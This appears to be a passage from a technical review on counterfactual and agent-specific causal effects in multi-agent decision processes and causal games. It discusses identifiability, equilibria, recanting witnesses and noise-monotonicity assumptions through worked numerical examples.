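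Freezing the executor's action isolates the direct effect of the inspector's report, which is zero. To explain a single past event, the right choice is to keep policies unchanged and let actions respond. Suppose the inspector said "safe" at a hazardous site, and the executor trusted the report and went ahead. An honest report would have made the executor hold back and saved 10 units. An executor that knew the inspector always says "safe" would have held back despite the report, but this one did not know.

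New policies are the right choice for predicting the effect of a lasting rule or a known habit. A site owner who wants to know the effect of keeping an inspector with this reputation should compare 1.4 with 0. The loss is 1.4 units per job in lost work, and there are no accidents. Using −1.6 instead of 0 would more than double the estimated loss and attribute it to accidents that the executor would avoid.

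But knowing about the habit does not always prevent harm. If the hazard were present with probability 0.1, going ahead blindly would average 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the executor would go ahead even if it knew about the habit, and harm would occur 10% of the time. The executor holds back only when the probability of a hazard is above one in six.

Choosing between unchanged and new policies can be difficult when a change lasts for a whole run. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) measures an agent's contribution by replacing all its actions with those of a baseline, such as a random policy, and uses a model fitted to past runs to predict how the other agents respond. The longer an agent acts at random, the less likely the others would be to keep treating it as before. People also adapt to lasting rules. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) reviews research on people who change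 or misreport their characteristics to get a favourable decision. Some of these changes are real improvements rather than gaming.

### Policies as variables

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents both unchanged and new policies in one model, the causal game. A causal game has a causal graph like an SCM's, but some variables are decisions and others are utilities, which agents try to maximise. A decision has no equation until its agent chooses a decision rule, and an agent's policy is the set of its decision rules.

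Hammond and colleagues then add a second layer to the graph. Each decision gets an extra parent that holds its decision rule, and every other variable gets one that holds its probabilities. Arrows also run between these parents, because agents choose their rules based on how the game works and the rules other agents follow. In the inspection example, the executor's rule depends on the probability of a hazard and on the inspector's rule. If the inspector's best rule also depends on the executor's, the arrows form a loop, which the model allows in this layer but not among the ordinary variables.

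Predicting which policies the agents will choose requires an assumption about how they choose. The usual assumption is that each agent does as well as it can given the others' policies, which makes their policies a Nash equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues also allow weaker assumptions, such as that agents settle for a policy close enough to the best.

A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable after the agents have fixed their policies, so the analyst solves the original game and then makes the change. For a pre-policy intervention, the analyst changes a decision rule or a probability and then solves the new game. Setting the report to "safe" post-policy gives −1.6, and setting the inspector's rule to "always say safe" pre-policy gives 0. The names refer to what the agents know when they choose their policies, not to the order of moves in the game. Freezing actions is a post-policy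 intervention on every later action.

Hammond and colleagues' main example is a hiring game. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. University costs the worker 1 unit if hard-working and 2 if lazy, and a job is worth 5. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Its hiring system sees only whether the worker went to university. The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

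- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires people without degrees. The worker averages 5.
- Half the hard workers go and no lazy ones do. The firm hires all graduates and 80% of the others, and the worker averages 4.
- Everyone goes, and the firm hires graduates. The worker averages 3.5.

Suppose a lottery now decides who goes to university, and each worker has a 50% chance. If the firm knows this before it sets its hiring policy, it can't infer anything about a worker from a degree, and its best policy is to hire everyone. The worker's average payoff is then 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

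If the firm does not know, the average can be anything from 1.75 to 4.25, depending on the equilibrium. In an equilibrium where nobody goes to university, for example, the firm never meets a graduate, so its policy toward graduates could be anything, and lottery winners may end up with a degree and no job. Hammond and colleagues find the same problem when someone forces the worker to attend without the firm's knowledge. They give −1.5 and 3.5 as the possible averages, but every value in between is also possible. In this game, then, letting the firm adapt makes the answer more definite.

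A counterfactual about a recorded run also needs an assumption about agents that act at random. Hammond and colleagues assume that an agent makes a separate random draw for each decision rule and each situation, so its action under the old rule provides no information about what it would have done under a new one. They propose this as a default when nothing more is known about how the agent randomizes.

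### When only some agents know

Hammond and colleagues' interventions are visible either to all agents or to none. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) allow any agent to know about any subset of the changes. They order the changes so that each agent's view of the game matches one stage. At each stage, the agents who will see no further changes choose their policies, and the analyst fixes those policies before making the next change.

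One of their examples has a leader and a follower, with these payoffs for the leader and the follower in that order:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so in equilibrium the leader plays T, the follower plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the commitment is secret, the follower still plays L and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 for the secret commitment, but their payoff table gives 1.) Committing to B thus raises the leader's payoff by 1 if the follower knows about it and lowers it by 1 if not. The leader can do better still by publicly committing to randomize between T and B. With equal probabilities, the follower plays R and the leader averages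 3.5.

In another example, Alice and Bob are the prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. The authorities then decide to release both if both cooperate, but only Alice hears about it. She now sees two equilibria, both cooperating and both defecting, so Mishra and colleagues have her choose at random between cooperating and defecting. Bob still defects. The expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the only rule change made one outcome more lenient.

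This result depends on Alice reasoning as if Bob had heard the news too. If she knew that he had not, she would expect him to defect and would defect herself, so the total would stay at 4 years. The prediction therefore depends both on which agents know about a change and on what each agent believes the others know.

### Choosing among equilibria

When a new game has several equilibria, the effect of the change has no single value unless the analyst adds a rule for choosing among them. Suppose the inspector shares the executor's gains and losses, and both are free to choose their policies. In one equilibrium, the inspector is honest, the executor trusts the reports, and the average is 1.4. In another, the inspector always says "safe", the executor always holds back, and the average is 0. The second is an equilibrium because the executor gains nothing by trusting an uninformative report, and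 the inspector gains nothing by being honest with an executor that ignores its reports.

If the loss from an accident falls from 10 units to 9 and both agents know this, both equilibria remain. The average after the change could be 1.4 or 0, depending on which one the agents play. If they had been in the honest equilibrium, the change might appear to make the average 1.4 units worse, even though it gave neither agent a reason to behave differently.

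Hammond and colleagues suggest reporting the whole set of answers, its highest and lowest values, or only claims that are true in every equilibrium. They also mention assigning probabilities to the policies. Mishra and colleagues' algorithm picks an equilibrium uniformly at random. With these two equilibria, repeated runs would average 0.7, which neither equilibrium produces.

Mishra and colleagues also describe a test that needs no selection rule. A change passes if the worst equilibrium after it is at least as good as the best one before it. For instance, if the aim is to maximise the worker's chance of a job in the hiring game, making everyone hard-working passes, because the worker would then get a job in every equilibrium. Many useful changes would fail this test. Reducing the loss from an accident to 9 fails when the aim is a higher average, because the worst equilibrium afterwards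 gives 0 and the best one before gave 1.4.

For a recorded run, the analyst must also decide which of the old policies carry over. The simplest approach, which Hammond and colleagues use in their examples, is to recompute all the policies, but this can discard information from the record about which equilibrium the agents were playing. Their alternative keeps as many of the recorded policies as possible, but it takes more work to identify which ones the change could have affected. An analyst could also assume that agents keep their policies unless they have a reason to change them. In the inspection example, this assumption would keep the average at 1.4.

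### Agents that learn

In practice, agents often find out about a change by experiencing it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, illustrate the two kinds of intervention with a mouse that repeatedly looks for cheese. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but the ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 75% of the time. Once it has learned to head right, it finds the cheese 70% of the time.

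Changing the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 for a single episode is a post-policy intervention. The mouse still heads right, and its chance of success falls to 30%. Making the same change in every episode is a pre-policy intervention, because the mouse has time to learn to head left, and its success rate returns to 70%. The 30% figure applies to a mouse that finished learning before the change, and the 70% figure to one that has had enough time to adjust, so neither gives the success rate while the mouse is still adjusting.

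In the inspection example, if the executor does not know that the inspector has begun to say "safe" every time, it may trust the reports until its first accident. On average, such an executor first completes 2.3 safe jobs and gains 4.7 units, then loses 10 in the accident, for a total of −5.3. Over 100 jobs, an executor that never stopped trusting the reports would average −160, and one that knew from the start would get 0. The executor that learns from its accident ends up much closer to 0, which is the prediction for new policies, but that prediction does not include the accident.

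A learning agent can be held fixed by keeping either the policy it had at the moment of the change or its method of learning, which lets the policy change during the run. Keeping the method of learning fits the MMDP framework if the state includes the agent's memory, because one unchanging policy then maps the situation and the memory to an action. Everything the agent learns during the run then counts as a response. For a long run, this can give almost the same answer as letting agents follow new policies.

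Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policies if their actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, most policies trained with reinforcement learning are not agents by themselves, because they no longer change once training ends. Kenton and colleagues count the system that includes the training process as an agent, because that process does adapt. If the executor were such a trained policy, the figure of −1.6 would hold even for a lasting change, until someone retrained the executor. The case of a language model with fixed weights is less clear, because a warning about the inspector in its prompt could immediately change its actions. If the state includes the prompt, that change is a response under an unchanged policy.

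### Recorded actions that no longer fit

Freezing actions avoids all questions about policies, but a recorded action may be impossible in the new situation. Suppose agent 1 saved a report under the name "draft", and agent 2 later deleted "draft". If agent 1 had called the file "final" instead, agent 2's recorded command would have nothing to delete. As with the clinician who accepts every recommendation, the effect depends on the action's label in the model. If the label is the literal command, the command fails and the report survives, but if it is "delete the report", agent 2 deletes "final".

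In an MMDP, each agent has the same set of actions in every state, so Triantafyllou and colleagues' definitions always apply. But the modeler has to decide what an action does in states where it makes no sense. It could do nothing, produce an error, or be replaced by the nearest possible action. This choice matters most when agents communicate in text, because a recorded reply may answer a message that nobody sent in the alternative run. An agent with frozen actions also does not react to errors, so it continues its recorded plan even when the first step has failed.

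### A parallel among firms

Economists face the same choice when they estimate the effect of a subsidy on a firm whose competitors and suppliers may respond. *What Is a Causal Effect When Firms Interact?* (Maté, 2026) distinguishes three effects. The partial-equilibrium effect holds all other firms' outcomes fixed, the local effect allows only directly connected firms to respond, and the full-equilibrium effect allows changes to spread through the whole network and back.

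Suppose a subsidy directly raises firm 1's output by 1 unit, and firms 1 and 2 each raise output by 0.4 units for every unit the other gains. The partial-equilibrium effect on firm 1 is 1. If firm 2 responds once, it gains 0.4 units, which raises firm 1's output by another 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 units, so the effect is 1.16. If the firms keep responding to each other, the effect is 1/(1 − 0.16), or about 1.19. In Maté's simulation of a larger, sparse network with the same strength of response, the average effect is 1.000 in partial equilibrium and 1.037 in full equilibrium. Maté argues that none of these effects is more correct than the others, because they are relevant to different policy questions.

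Partial equilibrium corresponds to frozen actions. Full equilibrium is closer to unchanged policies than to new ones, because each firm continues to respond to its neighbours in the same way. To predict new policies, we would also need to ask whether the subsidy changes how strongly firms respond to one another.

Estimating the wider effects requires stronger assumptions. For the partial-equilibrium effect, the choice of which firms get the subsidy must be unrelated to unobserved shocks to the firm itself. For the local effect, it must also be unrelated to shocks to connected firms, and for the full-equilibrium effect, to shocks anywhere in the network. Even when Maté assigned the subsidies independently of the shocks and used the correct network, the estimated strength of response averaged 0.70, compared with a true value of 0.40. The estimated direct effect was 0.968 (true value 1), and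 the estimated full-equilibrium effect was further off, at 1.126 (true value 1.037).

Counterfactuals about agents require more knowledge when the other agents can respond or change their policies. If their actions are frozen, a model of the environment is enough. If they respond under unchanged policies, we also need a model of how each agent behaves, including in situations it has never faced. Predicting new policies requires knowing what the agents want, what they know, and which equilibrium they would reach.

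### Hidden causes

In the MMDPs described so far, an agent's noise affects the outcome only through its action. *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) studies sequential games in which a hidden factor can influence both what an agent is inclined to do and the outcome. For example, a doctor's intuition may reflect something about the patient that the records leave out.

They illustrate this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect the sentences. In one version, both prisoners sense these circumstances correctly. In the other, both misread them. If someone else dictates the prisoners' actions, the two versions give identical results, and always defecting gives each prisoner an average of −1.9. If the prisoners follow their own inclinations, each averages 0 in the first version and −2.4 in the second.

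A model built entirely from dictated actions therefore cannot show what would happen if the agents responded as they usually do. Maiti and Bareinboim prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. For any ordinary sequential game in which some agent has a choice, they construct two games with hidden causes that match it under all dictated actions. When the agents follow their inclinations, one of these games leaves at least one agent worse off than in the original game's equilibrium and no agent better off, while the other leaves at least one agent better off and no agent worse off.

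Hidden causes also give agents more policies to choose from, because an agent can notice what it is inclined to do and use this as information. Prisoners who misread their circumstances can raise their average payoff from −2.4 to 0 by doing the opposite of what they are inclined to do. Maiti and Bareinboim call such policies counterfactual, although they do not involve revisiting a recorded run.

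An analyst who predicts new policies must therefore decide whether the agents can use their inclinations in this way. For the prisoners who misread their circumstances, the predicted average is 0 if they can and −1.9 if they cannot. This question does not arise in the MMDPs of Triantafyllou and colleagues, where an agent learns nothing useful from its inclination beyond the state it already sees.

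## Why observation and ordinary experiments do not fix the split

A quantity is identifiable if every causal model that fits the available data gives it the same value. Triantafyllou and colleagues count two models as fitting the same data if they have the same causal graph and observed probabilities. Shpitser and Pearl's *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2007) uses a standard that is easier to meet, because the data also include the results of every possible experiment. Agent-specific effects are generally not identifiable under either standard. An investigator could know an MMDP's transition probabilities and all the agents' policies exactly and still not know how much of an effect passed through the agents.

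### Two models that agree on every experiment

A quantity is not identifiable if two models imply the same distribution for all the data but give different values for the quantity. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on predicting the effects of a robot's actions, gives a simple pair. Both models use a standard normal noise variable U. In the shared-noise model, the next state is U whichever of two actions the robot takes. In the reversed-noise model, it is U after one action and −U after the other.

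Because the noise is symmetrically distributed, each action produces the same distribution of next states in both models, and the average difference between the actions is zero in both. But in a single run, switching actions changes nothing in the shared-noise model and changes the state by −2U in the reversed-noise model. If a higher state is better, switching does harm half the time in the reversed-noise model and never in the shared-noise model.

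The same device can change the split between agents and environment without changing the total effect. Suppose an operator releases a trolley by pressing a red or a green button, and either button sends it down the left or right track with equal probability. A robot sees which track the trolley is on and steps onto the other one. A collision would do 10 units of damage. The operator pressed red, the robot stepped aside, and an investigator asks what pressing green would have changed.

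After green, the trolley would have taken the same track as after red if the noise is shared, and the other track if the noise is reversed. The robot would have avoided it in both cases, so the total effect is zero. The robot-specific effect keeps the trolley on the track it took after red but has the robot move as it would have after green. The robot then still steps aside with shared noise, but steps in front of the trolley with reversed noise.

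| Effect of pressing green | Shared noise | Reversed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 0 |
| Robot-specific | 0 | +10 |
| State-specific | 0 | +10 |
| Reverse state-specific | 0 | +10 |

No experiment can distinguish these models. An experimenter could press either button, force the trolley onto a track, tell the robot where to stand, or combine these, and both models would predict the same frequencies. They differ only in where the trolley would have gone on the same release if the other button had been pressed, which no one can observe because each release happens only once.

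### The recanting witness

The robot-specific effect requires two values for the trolley's track, because the damage depends on the track after red and the robot's decision depends on the track after green. Avin and colleagues call a variable a recanting witness when it must respond to the changed action along one path and to the original action along another.

In an MMDP, the state just after the action is in this position, because the action can affect later actions and later states only through it. Suppose every agent is an effect agent and the outcome Y is the state after next. Let a* be the reference action, a the alternative, and b a joint action of all the agents. The average outcome in the third world is then

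Σ P(S(a*) = s and S(a) = s′) × π(b | s′) × E[Y | s, b],

where S is the state just after the action and the sum runs over all s, s′ and b. The agents choose b in response to s′, but the outcome depends on s. Experiments can supply every part of this formula except the joint probability of the two states. They show how often each state follows each action, but not how often one run would have led to s after a* and to s′ after a. For the trolley, the probability that both buttons would lead to the left track is 1/2 with shared noise and 0 with reversed noise.

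Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even the forward-looking agent-specific effect is non-identifiable, for any set of effect agents, if the outcome lies more than one step after the action. (In the next state, the effect is zero because the agents have not yet had a chance to respond.) They start with an outcome two steps after the action. The state just after the action affects this outcome both directly and through the effect agents' responses. The agent-specific effect needs the reference action on the direct path and the alternative on the path through the agents, and Avin and colleagues had shown that this pattern prevents identification. Later outcomes depend on this one, so they have the same problem. The reverse state-specific effect is the total agent-specific effect minus the total effect. Since experiments do determine the average total effect, the reverse state-specific effect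 is non-identifiable too.

The theorem covers MMDPs as a class, but some individual MMDPs are exceptions. If the next state involves no chance, as in the pump example, experiments reveal both states, leaving no ambiguity. The joint probability also does not matter if the outcome is the sum of one term for the state and another for the agents' actions, because the average then depends only on each state's separate probability. For an outcome two steps after the action, the ambiguity therefore requires both chance in the environment and an interaction between the state and the agents' responses.

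Simple mediation problems without a recanting witness are easier. Steen and Vansteelandt show that the average nested outcome is then

E[Y(a, M(a*))] = Σₘ E[Y | a, m] × P(m | a*),

and data can supply both factors. In the pump example with the faulty gauge, the pump runs in 90% of high-pressure runs, and a running pump does 3 units of damage at low pressure. The average is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and subtracting the 9.2 units that high pressure does on average gives the natural direct effect of −6.5 found earlier. The formula assumes that the mediator's value under a* is independent of the outcome under a with the mediator set to m. Independent noise variables guarantee this, but Steen and Vansteelandt point out that no study design can verify it, because the two values belong to different worlds.

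### Evidence from a run that has already happened

Conditioning on a factual trajectory makes identification harder because the action under study conflicts with what happened. Shpitser and Pearl point out that no trial can show how many of the people who died after a treatment would have survived without it.

If there are only two treatments, observational and experimental data together determine how people who took one would have fared on the other. Suppose half of all patients choose a drug and 70% of them recover, while 50% recover in a trial that gives everyone the drug. Since 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%, the patients who went without the drug would have had a 30% chance of recovering with it. This calculation works when the evidence about each patient is only which treatment they chose, but not when it also includes the outcome.

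In the earlier example of a patient with two possible treatments, the first treatment left the patient stable, so U is below 0.7. The 57% chance that the patient would have been stable on the second treatment assumed that it works when U is below 0.4. An equation in which it works when U is above 0.6 would match every trial equally well, because that also has probability 0.4. But under that equation, only values of U between 0.6 and 0.7 make the patient stable on both treatments, so the chance is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%.

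The total counterfactual effect therefore loses its definite value as well:

| Outcome at least two steps after the action | Average over fresh runs | One recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Experiments determine it | Not identifiable in general |
| Agent-specific effect | Not identifiable in general | Not identifiable in general |

Triantafyllou and colleagues note that experimental data would not change their results. They get a single value by assuming noise monotonicity, which rules out equations that reverse the noise. Other researchers calculate bounds instead.

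### Hidden common causes

So far, the noise variables have been independent. If a hidden factor affects both an action and the outcome, records can mislead even about average effects. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give one treatment to senior patients and another to everyone else. For one setting of the model, no patient recovers on the treatment given to seniors, while 37.5% recover on the other. But if age had played no part in who got which treatment, the recovery rates would have been 40% and 30%, so the treatment given to seniors is better.

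Randomizing the treatment solves this problem, and complete records of what each agent saw can solve it too. Yang and colleagues show that an unobserved part of the environment does not bias the estimated effect of an action, as long as the agent chooses its actions using only recorded information and sometimes takes each of the actions in question.

Other hidden causes matter only in the mixed world. In Robins and colleagues' river-blindness example, some people are more willing than others to accept medical treatment. Outside the trial there is no clinic, so willingness affects eyesight only through who takes the drug. Inside the trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so willingness affects only who accepts the clinic's treatment for side effects. Researchers can therefore measure the drug's average effect correctly in both settings.

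The natural direct effect concerns people who have access to the clinic but take the drug only if they would have chosen it outside the trial. Those who would have chosen it are also more likely to accept the clinic's treatment, because they are more willing in general. The data do not show how this group in particular would fare, because nobody in the trial chose whether to take the drug. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume independent noise, which excludes traits such as willingness that affect both decisions, and they leave hidden common causes to future work.

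### Experiments that separate the paths

One response is to look for experiments that create the mixed world. Robins and colleagues split a treatment into separate components, which turns a claim about mediation into a prediction about a future trial. When the effects are identifiable, the formula for calculating them from data is the same as for nested counterfactuals, but the two approaches can differ when there is a recanting witness.

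Suppose the trolley button has two wires, one to the track and one to a screen that shows the robot where the trolley is. An experimenter could send "red" to the track and "green" to the screen, but the screen would still need a track to display. If the displayed track were drawn at random, the robot would step in front of the trolley half the time, for an average of 5 units of damage under both shared and reversed noise. This average is not the robot-specific effect, which is 0 or 10, because the screen shows a new random draw instead of the track that this particular release would have taken after green.

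In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) call a counterfactual distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it through some sequence of physical actions. Realizability differs from identifiability, which means that the distribution can be calculated from other data. Their basic constraint is that each unit, such as a patient or a single run, can go through each causal mechanism only once. Within that limit, an experimenter can sometimes give one mechanism a changed input while other mechanisms receive the original value.

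Raghavan and Bareinboim give the example of an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. Auditors want to know whether it penalizes certain car colours. Colour might also affect speeding, because other drivers may react differently to a red car. The auditors record blue cars on the road, then edit the footage to make them red. The AI then sees a red car moving at the speed it had when it was blue. Its decision about that car is a nested counterfactual, which even data from a randomized trial could not identify in this example. The auditors' experiment works because the AI detects colour only through the pixels, which they can edit.

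Raghavan and Bareinboim also give an algorithm that checks, from a causal graph and a list of available interventions, whether a distribution is realizable. The joint probability of the trolley's two tracks is not realizable, because the same release would have to go through the same mechanism twice. No trial can measure the probability that one unit would respond in opposite ways to two actions either, so *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats it as an assumption. Setting this probability to zero for the trolley would amount to choosing the shared-noise model.

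Park and Lee extend realizable counterfactuals to bandit problems, in which a decision maker chooses repeatedly and learns from the rewards. The available options can include sending different versions of an input to different mechanisms in the same run. The analyst must first state which options the experimental setup allows. Their algorithms then remove redundant and inferior options while keeping at least one optimal option.

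### What live software agents allow

Software agents often receive their inputs as text, so an experimenter can easily show one agent a message that the rest of the system never received. In the one-step sepsis case, suppose a software reviewer replaces the clinician. The experimenter shows it recommendation E, but if the reviewer accepts, the patient still gets C. The reviewer decides once and the patient responds once, so each run is a sample from the third world. The experimenter can estimate the average reviewer-specific effect by comparing these runs with ordinary runs under C, without knowing how the noise works.

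This is no longer possible over two steps, because the patient would have to go through the same period twice, once with each treatment.

Another agent can cause the same difficulty. Suppose B and C both read a message from A, C posts a reply, and B reads that reply before acting again. If B is the only effect agent, its second action must respond to what C would have posted after the changed message, but the environment must receive what C posted after the original, so C has to respond to both messages. A person could not do this without remembering the first attempt, but an experimenter can run a copy of a software agent with the same memory, settings and random seed.

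The environment is harder to copy if it includes patients, markets or members of the public. If it is software, experimenters can save its state and try another action with the same random seed, as Yang and colleagues propose for robot simulators. When the software is itself the system being studied, this shows what would have happened. But if the software models something else, such as a patient, the way it uses random numbers is an assumption. Two programmers could write trolley simulators, one with shared noise and one with reversed noise, and both would match all records of the real trolley.

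The mechanisms in a past run have already operated, so unless experimenters can restore the system to its earlier state, they can only sample new runs. Those runs give average effects, not the effect in the run that went wrong.

### Recanting twins

Another response is to replace the quantity with one that ordinary data can determine. In 2023, Díaz introduced the recanting twin, a random draw from the witness's distribution that replaces the witness on one of the conflicting paths. In the trolley screen example, simply inserting a random draw would be misleading, because the draw does 5 units of damage on average even with shared noise, where changing the button makes no difference in any run.

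Recanting-twin effects avoid this by using random draws on both sides of the comparison. To measure the effect through the robot, we compare the damage when the robot responds to the actual track after green with the damage when it responds to the actual track after red. In both cases, an independent draw determines which track the trolley is on when the damage is calculated. The average damage is 5 units in both cases, so the effect is 0. This is correct for shared noise, but it misses the robot-specific effect of +10 for reversed noise. Every path that never makes a difference has a twin effect of zero, but so do some paths that sometimes make one.

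Le and colleagues compared twin effects with natural path-specific effects, which keep each individual's own values throughout. They simulated 320 settings in which a path could help some individuals and harm others. Depending on the scenario, the two kinds of effect had different signs in 5% to 43% of cases and gave different rankings of paths in 15% to 56%. The amount of disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments, which cannot be learned from data.

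The two kinds of effect are equal if the outcome model is linear, with no interaction between the witness and the later mediator. They have the same sign if a path affects everyone in the same direction. For binary outcomes, Le and colleagues also derive bounds on the gap between the two effects, and researchers can calculate these bounds from data. But the twin effects of the four paths do not generally add up to the total effect, and a fifth term makes up the difference.

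Twin effects could be useful for comparing how two designs of a multi-agent system behave on average. They are much less suitable for investigating a single accident, because the random draw discards that run's noise.

### Hidden recanting witnesses

Sometimes the recanting witness is also missing from the data. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) considers a treatment that affects a hidden variable M₁ and a recorded mediator M₂. M₁ also affects M₂, and both affect the outcome. The paper shows how to recover the effect that goes directly from the treatment to M₂ and then to the outcome. M₁ keeps its untreated value throughout this calculation, so it doesn't need to take two conflicting values. The effect through M₁ and then M₂ remains unidentifiable.

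The method replaces M₁ with two recorded proxies. The first proxy must be independent of the treatment, M₂ and the second proxy, given M₁. The second must be independent of M₂ and the outcome, given M₁ and the treatment. The proxies must also contain enough information about M₁. For example, if M₁ and both proxies are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as M₁. Wu and colleagues still assume independence between variables in different worlds.

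A standard MMDP does not contain the path that proxy methods recover, because an action reaches later agents only through the next state. The path exists if the analyst divides the state into a message, which tells other agents about the action, and a hidden condition of the environment. Even then, suitable proxies may be hard to find in the agents' logs. If an agent bases its decision on a reading of the hidden condition, the reading affects M₂ directly, so it cannot serve as either proxy.

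## Assumptions about randomness, and bounds without them

Experiments do not show how a single run would have gone under different causes, so calculating a single value for an agent-specific effect requires an assumption about the noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values have a fixed order, and a higher noise value never moves the variable down that order when its causes are held fixed. They prove that, given these orders, every agent-specific effect has a single value. Other researchers make different assumptions, or make none and report a range of possible values.

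### One patient, several answers

Suppose patients die with probability 0.3 under treatment C and 0.2 under treatment E. One patient died under C. Would E have saved them?

Suppose the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1, and death is ordered before survival. Noise monotonicity then implies that the patient dies under C if U is below 0.3 and under E if U is below 0.2. This patient died under C, so U is below 0.3. E would have saved them if U is between 0.2 and 0.3, so the chance that E would have saved them is 0.1/0.3, or 1/3.

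In this example, noise monotonicity means that E never kills a patient whom C would have saved. If E does kill some of those patients, it must save more of the patients who die under C to reach the same death rate, so 1/3 is too low. At the extreme, the two treatments kill entirely different people. For example, patients might die under C if U is below 0.3 and under E if U is above 0.8, which reverses the order for E only. E would then certainly have saved this patient. If each treatment instead has its own independent noise, a death under C provides no information about E, and the chance of survival under E is 0.8, as for any new patient.

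All three models predict the same results in every trial. The trial data allow any value from 1/3 to 1, and assuming noise monotonicity gives the lowest. With two outcomes, this assumption always yields the model in which changing the cause changes the outcome as rarely as possible.

This makes noise monotonicity a cautious assumption for claims that a different action would have prevented a harm, but a less cautious one for dividing an effect between the agents and the environment. In the trolley example, noise monotonicity selects the shared-noise model, where the robot-specific effect of pressing green is 0, and rules out the reversed-noise model, where that effect is +10. An investigator who relied on this assumption would conclude that the outcome did not depend on the robot's response to the change.

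### The formula

Let X(c) be the value that X would take if its direct causes had the values c. For any values x₁, …, xₖ and any causes c₁, …, cₖ, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, under noise monotonicity,

P(X(c₁) = x₁ and … and X(cₖ) = xₖ) = max(0, minᵢ P(X ≤ xᵢ | cᵢ) − maxᵢ P(X < xᵢ | cᵢ)),

where ≤ and < refer to the order of X's values.

In the proof, each condition corresponds to an interval of noise values. With U uniform, the values that produce xᵢ under causes cᵢ run from P(X < xᵢ | cᵢ) to P(X ≤ xᵢ | cᵢ). All k conditions hold when U is in all k intervals, which means between the highest lower end and the lowest upper end. For the patient, death under C corresponds to values of U from 0 to 0.3, and survival under E to values from 0.2 to 1. The overlap has length 0.1, and dividing by the 0.3 probability of death under C gives 1/3 again.

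Because the noise variables are independent, the probability of any combination of hypothetical worlds is built from products of such terms, one for each variable. An agent-specific effect can depend on three values of the same state, from the factual run, the first world and the third world. The effect has a single value because the right-hand side of the formula contains only ordinary probabilities.

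Earlier identification results relied on the stronger assumption that different noise always produces a different value. One can then recover the noise exactly from the record, as with Joe's exam score. Triantafyllou and colleagues allow many noise values to produce the same outcome, which is necessary when the only outcomes are death and survival.

They also show that noise monotonicity does not restrict observable behaviour. For any MMDP, any policies and any order of each variable's values, uniform noise divided among the values in that order reproduces every transition probability and every policy. No data could therefore contradict the assumption or favour one order over another. In their later paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues say that the assumption therefore does not limit the MMDP or the policies and restricts only the counterfactuals, though these are what the analysis is meant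 to estimate.

### Values with no natural order

The formula gives the same answer for an order and its reverse, so the choice of order doesn't matter when there are only two outcomes. With three outcomes, the answer can depend on which value is in the middle.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to move up, down or straight, and it moves down. In the alternative run, it would have been in a place where it never moves up and is equally likely to move down or straight. If "down" is in the middle of the order, U is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent would have moved down with probability 1/2. If "up" or "straight" is in the middle, it would certainly have moved down. Blood pressure levels have a natural order of low, normal and high, but there is no reason to prefer "up, down, straight" to "up, straight, down".

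Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes. Under the action taken, outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and outcome 2 occurs. Under the alternative action, the probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 3 would certainly have occurred under the alternative action. The order 1, 2, 4, 3 makes outcome 4 certain, and the order 2, 1, 3, 4 makes outcome 2 certain. Every outcome possible under the alternative action is therefore certain under some order.

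Oberst and Sontag find the first of these answers unreasonable. The alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged, so why would outcome 2 have turned into outcome 3? They propose a condition called counterfactual stability to rule this out. Suppose outcome i occurred, with probability pᵢ under the actual action and pᵢ′ under the alternative. The outcome could have been j instead only if

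pⱼ′/pⱼ > pᵢ′/pᵢ,

so that the alternative raises the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i.

Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition and doesn't require the outcomes to be ordered. Each outcome j has its own noise Gⱼ, drawn from the standard Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the largest log pⱼ + Gⱼ occurs. The counterfactual uses the same noise with different probabilities.

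| Model | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2, 1, 3, 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 77% | 0% | 23% |

With two outcomes, counterfactual stability gives the same answer as noise monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model also gives the patient a 1/3 chance of survival under E. With three or more outcomes, stability alone allows many answers. The Gumbel-max model selects one, and Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish it from any other model that fits the same probabilities.

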